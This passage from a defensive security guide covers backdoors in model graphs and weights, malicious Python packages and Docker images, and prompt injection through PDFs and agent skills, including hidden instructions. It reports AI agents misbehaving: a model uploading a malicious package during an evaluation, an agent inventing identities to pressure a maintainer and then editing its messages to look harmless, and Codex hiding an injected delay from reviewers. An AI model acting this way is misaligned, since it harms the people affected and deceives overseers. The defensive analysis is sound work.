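| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 70% |

The modified models took about 1.2% longer to answer, and their normal answers looked the same. This backdoor matters most to companies that offer a model to the public, because any user who knows the phrase can remove the model's safeguards. Earlier work that Schulz and colleagues cite used graph edits to make Phi-3 mini produce a fixed phrase and an image model fail to recognise a particular person.

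Some reports say that graph backdoors survive fine-tuning (further training on new data), but Schulz and colleagues did not test this in *ShadowLogic*. They call it plausible because a graph edit survived in the earlier image model and because fine-tuning adjusts weights rather than the graph. They also did not test detection. They say they disguised the trigger check as ordinary matrix arithmetic, but their description of the method also includes an explicit "If" operator, which a reviewer could search for.

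As a defence, they recommend computing a digest of the whole graph and comparing it with a public list of trusted ones. An ordinary file digest also changes when someone edits the graph, if it covers more than the weights. Both methods need a trusted original, so they would reveal a tampered copy of Llama but could not check a new forecasting model from an unknown firm. The comparison should come before any optimisation, because optimising tools legitimately rewrite the graph.

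### Leaks between users in the same batch

A graph can also mix different users' data. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch to use the hardware more efficiently. The model should calculate each user's answer from that user's input alone. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few added operators can break this separation when one user's request contains a trigger.

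In one version of the attack, the graph copies another user's answer to the attacker. A second version sends the attacker's answer to the other user. Both work every time the trigger is present, because they only copy values from one position in the batch to another. A third version steers the other user's answer, for example towards a refusal. The researchers tested steering on three language models by trying to make each one repeat the user's question in its answer. With the best settings, this succeeded in 93%, 100% and 99% of cases, compared with 8%, 6% and 5% for the unmodified models. The attacker can't choose who shares a batch, so the method suits indiscriminate theft better than an attack on one person.

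Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that can prove a graph keeps users apart. It attaches a label to every number in the calculation to record whose input could have affected it. The label needs only two values, the lowest and the highest user number involved. When an operator combines two numbers, the checker keeps the smaller of the two lowest values and the larger of the two highest:

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

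For example, user 1's data has the label (1, 1) and user 3's has (3, 3). A result calculated from both has the label (1, 3), and the unequal numbers show that the users' data was mixed. The model's weights belong to no user, so they have the label (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. Later operators can't make the numbers equal again, because the first can only fall and the second can only rise. If every output's label contains only its own user's number, no other user's input can have affected that output.

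The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to keep users apart | 361 | 21% |
| Flagged for mixing users' data | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

Some files could get no verdict because the checker needs fixed tensor sizes, a model that uses batches, and a rule for every operator in the graph.

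None of the 269 flagged files appears to be malicious. They were flagged because of a standard operator that rounds numbers to 8 bits to save memory and time. It chooses the rounding step from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values run from 0 to 1, the step is 1/255, or about 0.004. If another user in the batch has a value of 10, the step becomes 10/255, or about 0.04, and the first user's numbers lose precision. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit, but one user's data does affect another's results.

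The checker's proof applies only to the input sizes tested, and an attacker could build a backdoor that works only at another size. The operator therefore has to check every size the server will use. The slowest models took less than 30 minutes each to check, so this is practical if there are only a few sizes. The proof also assumes that the server and the software that prepares the graph are sound, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

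The checker also does not look for backdoors that affect only one user. In the forecasting formula, the false answer depends on the input of the user who receives it, so every label would be correct and the model would pass. If the forecasting company uses the winning model only for itself, separation between users hardly matters, and the formula is the greater danger. If it sells forecasts to several customers, it needs to consider both the formula and leaks between customers. It could also process each customer's request separately, which prevents leaks within a batch but uses the hardware less efficiently.

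### Backdoors learned into the weights

A backdoor can also be in the weights themselves. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair a trigger with the wrong answer, and the model learns the connection. There is no separate t(x) or c to find. The graph is the same as a clean model's, and the backdoor is spread over numbers that nobody can interpret individually. Neither refusing external data, replacing the template nor supplying the graph would remove it. All three formats, including safetensors, can carry such a backdoor.

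People usually quantize a model's weights when they convert it to GGUF, which means storing each weight with fewer bits and slightly changing its value. *Mind the Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describes how to train a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. The method worked on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantization. The full-precision and quantized versions differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code and 85.0 points in inserting content the attacker wanted.

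This is another check-to-use gap, since a company could test the full-precision model thoroughly and then install a quantized copy that behaves differently. The company should test the exact file it will deploy, and repeat the tests if anyone converts that file to another format or precision. Even then, the tests will reveal the backdoor only if they include its trigger.

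## Installing Python wheels and running Docker images

The forecasting company can ask for a model's weights in a format that holds only numbers, but it can't do the same for software packages or container images, because these are programs it has to run. It can still control which package it receives, when the package's code runs and what that code can access.

### When a package's code runs

Python packages are distributed as source distributions or wheels. A source distribution contains source code and build instructions, which the installer must follow before it can install the package. A wheel is already built, so the installer only unpacks it and copies the files to where Python looks for packages. Code from a package can run at three moments.

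| Moment | What runs | Source distribution | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | `setup.py`, or another build program that the package chooses | Yes | No |
| Starting Python after installation | Certain lines in `.pth` files | Yes | Yes |
| Importing the package | The package's own files | Yes | Yes |

Pip, Python's standard installer, may have to run part of a source distribution's build to find out which other packages it needs, so even `pip download` can run an attacker's code. Pip also falls back on a source distribution when it finds no suitable wheel, unless the operator sets `--only-binary=:all:`.

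A wheel has no setup script, so it is safer to download and inspect. Installing it is still risky because it can contain a `.pth` file. These files list extra folders for Python to search, but Python also executes any line that begins with `import`. It does this every time it starts in that environment, even to run an unrelated program. An evaluator agent that starts Python for each step would probably trigger the code within seconds.

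Installing a wheel can also write files outside the package's own folder. A wheel called `demand-tools` could replace a file in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, and installers generally don't prevent this. The attacker's code would then run when any program imported NumPy, even if nothing ever imported `demand-tools`.

Installing a harmless wheel can also install a harmful one, because the installer fetches every dependency listed in the wheel's metadata, then the dependencies of those packages, and so on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier study of npm, the main JavaScript registry, in which installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. A privately submitted wheel can also specify a dependency by web address, which PyPI doesn't allow in packages it hosts.

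### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library for calling models from many providers, and some agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an exposed upload token. The token leaked through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed this process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would not have found the malicious code.

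In litellm 1.82.7, the malicious code was in `proxy_server.py`. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out that a program had to import the package to trigger it. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which ran the code every time Python started, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. PyPI's statement that the malware "ran on install" is therefore roughly right for 1.82.8 but not for 1.82.7.

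The code collected passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), it also installed a backdoor, so removing the package would not have been enough to clean a machine.

The two official accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads, even if every one of them was malicious. PyPI's figure fits the count better:

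119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152 minutes) ≈ 0.46

PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version and so got the newest. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because build servers may download the same package many times a day.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because its requirements file specified exact versions. Anyone who built their own image that day with a plain `pip install litellm` could have installed the malware, as could anyone who installed another package that depended on LiteLLM without specifying an exact version.

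A waiting period would also have helped. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore very recent releases, for example those less than three days old. A second compromised package, telnyx, was available for 3 hours 42 minutes, so a three-day wait would have blocked both it and LiteLLM. This method depends on someone else finding the malware first. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM to PyPI, and if everyone waited three days, discovery would depend mostly on security scanners.

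### Look-alike names and untrusted registries

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new projects, often with names that resemble popular ones. Bagmar and Saraf tested whether coding agents notice them. They hid attacks in the setup files of ordinary-looking Python projects, then asked each agent to install the project's dependencies. They tested nine combinations of model and harness on twelve kinds of attack.

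The agents corrected obvious misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run. They had more trouble with plausible alternatives, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. They did worst when the package name was correct but the registry was wrong, and almost every combination installed packages from an untrusted server.

A common way to add such a server is pip's `--extra-index-url` option. Pip then searches both registries and normally installs the highest version it finds, so an attacker's server can offer a package with a familiar name and a higher version number. Reviewers rarely object to the option because it has legitimate uses. Bagmar and Saraf found it in over 5,500 README files on GitHub.

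The harness mattered as much as the model. With the same model, one harness caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs, and another caught it in 9 of 30. When the registry was on an external website, the first harness caught it in 0 of 10 runs and the second in 10 of 10. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that passed a security test in one product will behave the same way in another.

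Security instructions in the prompt helped only with the danger they named. For example, a prompt about vulnerable versions raised detection of them from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. An ordinary program that checked names, sources and versions before each installation caught most of the problems that the prompts missed.

### Package names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker collects the names of these packages, registers them and waits for someone to install one on a model's advice.

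Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this happens. He gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each, half about Python and half about JavaScript. In November 2026, he checked the package names in their answers against the live registries.

| Model | Invented names, as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
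| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Every model did worse on Python than on JavaScript.

These figures replace the 4.62–6.10% in earlier versions of the paper, which counted some correct answers as errors because a Python package and the module it provides can have different names. Churilov repeated a study of models from 2023 and 2024 that found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore hardly improved, but the one open model in the new test is no longer far behind.

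All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers don't yet seem to be doing this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers also register such names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

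The models in this test could not look anything up. An agent that tries to install a package with an unregistered name gets an error and can choose another, so the rates don't measure how often agents install harmful packages.

However, checking that a package name exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run locally and flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented. Half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, but their descriptions looked suspicious. One was `pil`, which a user could easily mistake for the package name of the Pillow imaging library.

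An automatic check can at least block packages whose names nobody has registered. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built one that runs whenever a coding agent adds a dependency. It looks the package up in the registry, blocks the change if the package doesn't exist, and tells the agent to choose a real one. The harness runs the check, so the agent can't skip it.

YUL's main purpose is to stop agents from using outdated packages, which may have known vulnerabilities. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. YUL rejects an exact version unless it is the latest, which conflicts with a waiting period for new releases. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, this rule would have steered agents towards the malicious release. An intake service could instead require the newest version that is at least three days old and let a person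 approve urgent security fixes sooner.

### When the uploader is an AI agent

The malicious package that ran on 15 systems, mentioned earlier, came from a security test of Claude Mythos 5, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The model had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

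The model found a document telling the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It set out to register the name and upload malicious code under it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. After failing to obtain a phone number, it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. PyPI's security systems later removed the package.

In a fuller analysis published in September, Anthropic said it believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to test them. The number therefore reflects how quickly scanners examine new uploads and is weak evidence of how many developers would have installed the package. The scanner that exposed its credentials gave the model access to its owner's live database, so a scanner that runs packages needs the same isolation as any other worker that opens uploads.

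In July, Anthropic attributed the attack to the model's belief that everything around it was simulated. The September analysis found that the model had ignored strong evidence to the contrary. Researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly recognised such evidence only three times. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

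The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related case on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

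AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task look impossible without going outside it. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the method would threaten any project that accepts outside code. For example, if the forecasting company's orchestrator accepted a change after two approvals, an agent could supply both from invented accounts.

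### A dependency that rewrites an agent's instructions

A malicious package can also take control of the agent that installed it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with OpenAI's Codex and the AGENTS.md files described earlier.

The researchers made a small project that depended on a malicious Go library they had written. They asked Codex to change a greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside Codex and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex then followed the file's false instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. In a comment, it also asked other AI tools not to mention the delay, and the summary that human reviewers would see omitted the delay.

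NVIDIA reported the problem in July 2025. OpenAI decided not to change anything because a malicious dependency can already run code, and NVIDIA accepts this assessment as fair. But the demonstration adds to the usual risk because Codex was working in an isolated environment without internet access, where the library's own code could do little. By redirecting the agent, the library got its change into a proposed update that people could approve and run elsewhere.

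A harness can prevent this version of the attack by reading its instruction files before it installs anything and making them read-only. Reviewers should also read the actual changes rather than rely on the agent's summary, which the attacker may control.

### What a Docker image contains

A Docker image consists of layers and settings. Each layer is an archive of the files that one build step added, changed or deleted, and Docker stacks the layers to form a file system. A file that one step adds and a later step deletes is still in the earlier layer, so if a build copies in a password and deletes it in a later step, anyone with the image can recover it.

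In a Dockerfile, `FROM` names the image to start from, `COPY` adds files, and `RUN` executes a command during the build. `ENTRYPOINT` and `CMD` determine what runs when someone starts a container from the finished image. The starting image can contain `ONBUILD` instructions, which run whenever someone builds on top of it, and a reviewer who reads only the submitter's Dockerfile won't see them.

Downloading a Docker image doesn't run its programs, but Docker does unpack the layers, which carries the same risks as unpacking any archive. An agent that builds an image from a submitter's Dockerfile to scan it may run the attack before the scan starts.

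To inspect a finished Docker image safely, an evaluator should export its files and read them with the evaluator's own tools. Starting the image with a different command, such as a shell, is still unsafe because the shell also comes from the image and may be malicious.

### Tags and digests

An image's tag is a readable label such as `forecast:1.4` or `forecast:latest`. The image's owner can usually move the tag to a different image at any time, so the image can change between being checked and being used, as can a model repository loaded by name.

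If the scanner and the evaluator use the same digest, they download the same image, unless the digest refers to a list of images for different types of processor. In that case, a scanner on an Intel machine and an evaluator on an ARM machine can download different images. The service should therefore record the digest of the specific image it scanned.

Agents will often choose a tag unless something stops them. Sharma and colleagues tested two agents with GitHub Actions, which runs shared build steps and also uses movable tags. Both agents wrote such a tag from memory in all 30 runs. PyPI advises developers to use the full commit hash for these steps instead.

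### Code inside a container and escape to the host

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine that runs them, called the host. It has its own files and usually its own network connection, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.

Malicious code can do damage without escaping its container. It can use any password, shared folder or network connection the operator has given the container, and it can alter a model's score if the same container calculates it.

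Code escapes a container when it gains access to the host, and from there possibly to every other submission. The operator can make this easy by mistake. A container in "privileged" mode has few of the normal restrictions. Code that can reach the Docker socket, the channel for controlling Docker, can start a new container with full access to the host's files. People sometimes share the socket so that an agent can build images, which effectively gives the agent control of the host.

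Escapes can also result from flaws in the software that starts containers. CVE-2025-23266 affected the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. The toolkit runs some setup programs on the host with high privileges, and a malicious image could use them to run its own code there. Evaluators often need this toolkit because many models run on NVIDIA hardware. Operators should check their versions of the toolkit and the GPU Operator, which installs it on Kubernetes clusters, against NVIDIA's advisory.

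In November 2025, the developers of runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers, disclosed three more flaws: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. While runc prepares a container, it connects some files to the host and blocks access to others. An attacker who could influence this preparation, for example through a malicious image, could redirect some of these steps and possibly take over the host. The runc advisories list the fixed versions. Scanning or rebuilding images doesn't fix any of these four flaws, because they are in the host's software.

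### A procedure for packages

1. **Lock every version and hash.** Use a tool such as `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, and make the installer reject anything that doesn't match. The output of `pip freeze` is not enough because it contains no hashes. For a submitter's own wheel, a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since it arrived.
2. **Install only from an internal mirror.** Block other registries at the network, so that an agent can't follow an `--extra-index-url` instruction even if it wants to.
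3. **Wait before adding new releases to the mirror.** Three days would have been enough for LiteLLM and telnyx. Let a person approve a security fix sooner.
4. **Check each package before installation.** The harness should compare its name, source and version with the approved list, using a program that the agent can't edit.
5. **Inspect the wheel without installing it.** Apply the ZIP rules described earlier, then look for `.pth` files, unexpected commands and files that belong to other packages. Refuse source distributions, or build them in isolation.
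6. **Install into a temporary environment without credentials.** Delete the environment after each evaluation, so that a `.pth` file from one submission can't run during the next.

### A procedure for images

1. **Write the Dockerfile in-house if possible.** The forecasting company could ask submitters for a list of packages and add them to an image that it already trusts, which removes the need to accept outside Dockerfiles.
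2. **Build without secrets.** Use a temporary machine with no credentials and no access to the Docker socket, and allow network connections only to the internal mirror.
3. **Record the digest of the finished image.** Scan that image, and have every later agent refer to it by digest.
4. **Run the container with few permissions.** Use an ordinary user account instead of root, turn off privileged mode, and make the file system read-only where possible. Don't share the Docker socket or any host folder that the evaluation doesn't need. Calculate the score outside the container.
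5. **Update the host's container software promptly.** For images from strangers, add a stronger boundary than a container, such as a virtual machine, because the next flaw in runc or the NVIDIA toolkit may not have a fix yet.

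## Giving PDFs and skill packages to an agent

When an agent receives a PDF or a skill package, a program called a parser turns the file's bytes into text or pictures, and a language model then reads the result. An attacker can use the file to exploit a bug in the parser, as with the archives and model files described earlier. An attacker can also use it to attack the model with ordinary sentences, which requires no bug. A check that protects the parser often does nothing to protect the model, and vice versa.

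### What a PDF can contain

A PDF is a collection of objects that a program assembles into pages. Besides text, fonts and pictures, it can contain forms, scripts, attached files and actions that run when someone opens the document.

Scripts and automatic actions in a PDF matter mostly in desktop viewers and browsers, since text-extraction tools don't normally run them. But an agent that operates a whole desktop may well open a PDF in a viewer. A PDF can also contain attachments of any file type, including programs and other PDFs. If an extraction tool unpacks them, the intake service should delete them or treat each one as a new upload.

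### Flaws in two common text extractors

Apache Tika extracts text from many file types, and search engines and document systems often run it on everything they receive. Its flaw CVE-2025-66516 involved XFA, a way of storing forms in a PDF as XML. An XML document can define a placeholder, called an external entity, whose content comes from another file or a web address. A safe parser does not follow these placeholders in untrusted files, but Tika could, so a PDF could make it read a file on the server or contact an internal system. In an agent system, the extracted text could then include that file's contents, and the agent might quote them in its report.

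SecurityWeek reports that the flaw has a severity of 10 out of 10 and that flaws of this type can sometimes lead to code execution. The original advisory, CVE-2025-54988, published in August 2025, described a problem in Tika's PDF module. On 4 December, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) extended the warning to `tika-core` versions 1.13 to 3.2.1. OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* explains that the faulty code was in `tika-core` all along, so a team that updated only the PDF module is still vulnerable until it updates `tika-core` to 3.2.2 or later.

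The other flaw was in pdfminer.six, a Python library that extracts text from PDFs. Some PDFs name a table that converts their codes into characters, and the library stores its copies of these tables as pickles. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64512* explains that a malicious PDF could name a different folder and file, as long as the file name ended in `.pickle.gz`. The library would then load that file, and loading a pickle can run code.

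The attacker also had to place the pickle somewhere the library could reach, and an intake service might do this for them. If the forecasting company unpacks a submitter's bundle into one folder, the PDF could point to a pickle in the same bundle. Someone who inspected only the PDF would find no code.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025) is dated 7 November 2025, and version 20251107 of pdfminer.six fixes the flaw. On 12 November, CISA recorded that a demonstration of the attack existed. Other libraries, such as pdfplumber, use pdfminer.six internally, so a team may have installed it without choosing to.

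### Text that people don't see

A PDF gives each piece of text a position, font, size and colour. Text extractors mostly collect the characters and ignore their appearance. They can therefore pass the model text that a person looking at the page would not notice, such as white text on a white page, tiny text, text beyond the page's edge and text behind a picture.

An intake service can't reject every PDF with invisible text, because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised words over a page image so that people can search the text.

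Fonts can cause another mismatch. A PDF font can include one table that determines which shape to draw for each character code and another that determines which letter to extract. If the tables disagree, the model receives different text from what a human reviewer sees, which creates a check-to-use gap.

### How text in a file becomes an action

The harness puts the extracted text into the model's input, along with the operator's instructions and the user's request. It usually marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But this priority is only a learned tendency, unlike an operating system's permissions, which block a forbidden action regardless of how the request is worded.

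Suppose a submitter's accuracy report includes the sentence "Certified models do not require a test on unseen data." The intake agent may repeat this in its summary as if it were company policy, or use a tool to mark the bundle as approved. Every program has worked correctly, and the tool call looks ordinary in the log.

Agents in some products follow such text much more often than agents in others. Bagmar and Saraf tested coding agents with project setup files that directed them to unsafe packages. One harness caught an untrusted external registry in all 10 runs, while another using the same model caught it in none. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

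The user had asked these agents to act on the project's files, so the rates may not apply to an agent that only summarises a PDF. The forecasting company should test its own agents by putting harmless instructions in sample reports, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the harness.

### Three ways to treat a PDF

Rendering turns each PDF page into an image, and the model receives only the images. This leaves out metadata, scripts, attachments and most invisible text. It also solves the font problem, because the model and the human reviewer see the same shapes. Very small or faint text may survive, and a model can read details that a person overlooks. The drawback is that a model may misread figures in a dense table. The renderer also has to parse the file and may have flaws of its own, so it needs isolation too.

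Extracting text in isolation means running the extractor in a temporary process with no credentials, no network connection and no access to other submissions. An attacker who exploited the Tika flaw in that process could read few files of value. But the extractor still passes on all the text, including the invisible text.

Removing active content means rewriting the PDF without its scripts, attachments, automatic actions and XFA forms. This would have blocked the Tika attack unless the rewriting tool had a similar flaw. It would probably not have blocked the pdfminer.six attack, because PDFs use references to character tables for ordinary text.

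| Treatment | Protection for the parser | Protection for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering pages to images | Later programs never open the PDF, but the renderer is exposed | Removes most text that people can't see |
| Extracting text in isolation | Limits the damage from a flaw | None |
| Removing active content | Removes some of what later programs might process | Little, because the page text stays |

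None of these treatments stops a model from obeying a sentence in plain view.

For the forecasting company, rendering in isolation is probably the best choice because it helps both readers. The company could also extract the text separately and compare it with the output of text-recognition software run on the rendered images. A sentence that appears only in the extracted text deserves a person's attention. Recognition errors will cause some false alarms, so the comparison should look for whole missing sentences rather than single words.

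### What a skill contains

Skills are harder to secure than PDFs because people install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions, whereas an agent shouldn't follow instructions in a PDF such as an accuracy report.

A skill is a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file, which gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that the scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

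According to the security researcher Zavodchik, the harness first loads only a skill's description and adds the rest when a task needs it, to save space in the model's input. A short test may therefore never load the malicious part.

### Harm in the prose, the scripts or both

Liu and colleagues found examples of each.

| Where the harm was | What the skill did |
|---|---|
| Prose | An email skill told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages, without asking or telling the user |
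| Script | A calculator skill's Python file gave the attacker remote control of the computer |
| Both | A copy of a genuine presentation skill had three extra lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which sent the user's files to the attacker |

A code scanner would miss the problem in the email skill, and someone who read only the calculator's description would miss the problem there. The presentation skill is the hardest to judge because backing up a file is a normal step and a script that uploads files could be legitimate. A reviewer has to read both the backup step and the script, then ask whether the user would expect a presentation tool to send files to that address.

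Some skills interfered with the agent's other safeguards. One banned the tool the agent used to ask its user questions. Another redirected all requests for Claude through the attacker's server, which could then read every prompt and document.

### The study of 98,380 skills

Liu and colleagues collected every skill they could find on two public registries in January 2026. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that downloads and runs a script, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions. They ran each suspicious skill for up to 60 seconds in a container with fake passwords and keys, and checked whether the skill sent them anywhere. Two researchers then reviewed the skills that behaved suspiciously.

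| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 |

The 157 confirmed malicious skills were 0.16% of the total. The study attributes 85 of them (54.1%) to one actor, who used a single template to imitate 85 brands. Each copy told users their credentials would stay private while it installed the attacker's software. The other 72 are a minority, so any average across all 157 mainly reflects this one template.

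This affects the study's best-known figure, that 84.2% of the malicious elements (532 of 632) were in `SKILL.md`. The figure also covers only the elements' location. Only 209 of the 632 worked by manipulating the agent or hiding instructions from readers, so at least 323 of the 532 in `SKILL.md` must have been something else, such as a command to download a program. Attackers put most of their material in the instruction file, but much of it is still recognisable as a command.

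The registries have since removed all 157 skills, but the true number of malicious skills was probably higher. The researchers re-examined a tenth of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and judged 1.9% of that sample to be missed attacks. At that rate, the full 4,130 would include about 78 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test. The study doesn't establish how many of these would have done harm, so the upper limit is very uncertain.

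### Why estimates differ so much

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) classified 6,637 of 35,878 skills as malicious, more than a hundred times the rate that Liu and colleagues found. Two other counts gave rates in between. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. The security company ESET flagged more than 3,000 among roughly 900,000, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

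| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted for scanning | 6,637 | 18.5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how each group obtained its skills. People often send a file to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, so its 18.5% doesn't measure how likely a skill from a registry is to be malicious. The groups also required different evidence. Liu and colleagues had to see a skill misbehave before counting it as malicious, whereas a scanner can flag one for its text alone.

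VirusTotal's sample is more useful for describing what malicious skills look like. Of the malicious skills in the sample, 62% contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions.

### Instructions hidden from reviewers

Most of these instructions are visible to anyone who looks at the file. VirusTotal found hidden ones in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%).

| Method | Skills | How to find it |
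|---|---|---|
| Many blank lines before the instruction | 56 | Remove runs of blank lines and read the end of the file |
| A comment that web pages and previews don't display | 28 | Read the raw file |
| Invisible characters | 6 | Remove or decode them |

These are minimum counts, but they suggest that a careful reader of the raw file would see the instruction in nearly all cases. The reader might not recognise it as harmful, though, because many of these instructions are written to resemble a routine setup step.

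One skill for looking up World Health Organization data had 733 blank lines before its last instruction, which was to always report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. That instruction didn't steal anything or run any code. A similar line in a weather-data skill could ruin the forecasting company's evaluations without a sandbox detecting it.

Another skill was presented as a tool for checking an agent's memory for hidden characters, but it used hidden characters to store a new instruction there. It also contained a paragraph telling automated reviewers to mark it as safe. A language model that reviews skills is therefore exposed to prompt injection, just like the agent it protects.

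An instruction in the agent's memory can remain after the skill that wrote it is uninstalled. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what an agent does the next time it starts. After uninstalling such a skill, someone also has to check the memory and instruction files it could have changed.

### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a person's computer and can execute commands there. Users extend it with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills.

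In the ClawHavoc campaign, the instructions presented the malware as something the user had to install first, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026). The agent downloaded and ran the malware, which stole browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Published counts of malicious skills range from about 300 to 1,184, mainly because they count different things. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account, "hightower6eu", published more than 300. Help Net Security also reports more than 300, but for the whole ClawHavoc campaign. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing scanners, contains 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. It attributes them to a few large campaigns, and 607 of them (86.3%) used the same fake requirement trick. The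 1,184 figure would make sense if it covered every malicious skill ever found on the registry, including those since removed.

Copies and dates also affect the totals. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the technical report behind the count of 76, counted a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or account. It also warned that its total would be out of date by publication, because attackers often upload many skills at once. The figures are therefore evidence that a few attackers can fill a registry quickly, but adding them together or reading them as a growth curve would be misleading.

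ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every new skill, block those it judges malicious and scan the rest again each day.

### A link whose content changed after review

Repeated scans of a skill's files wouldn't have caught the attack that the security firm AIR demonstrated in June 2026. AIR built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to design a web page using Stitch, a real Google tool. AIR submitted the skill to a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The skill was accepted after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram.

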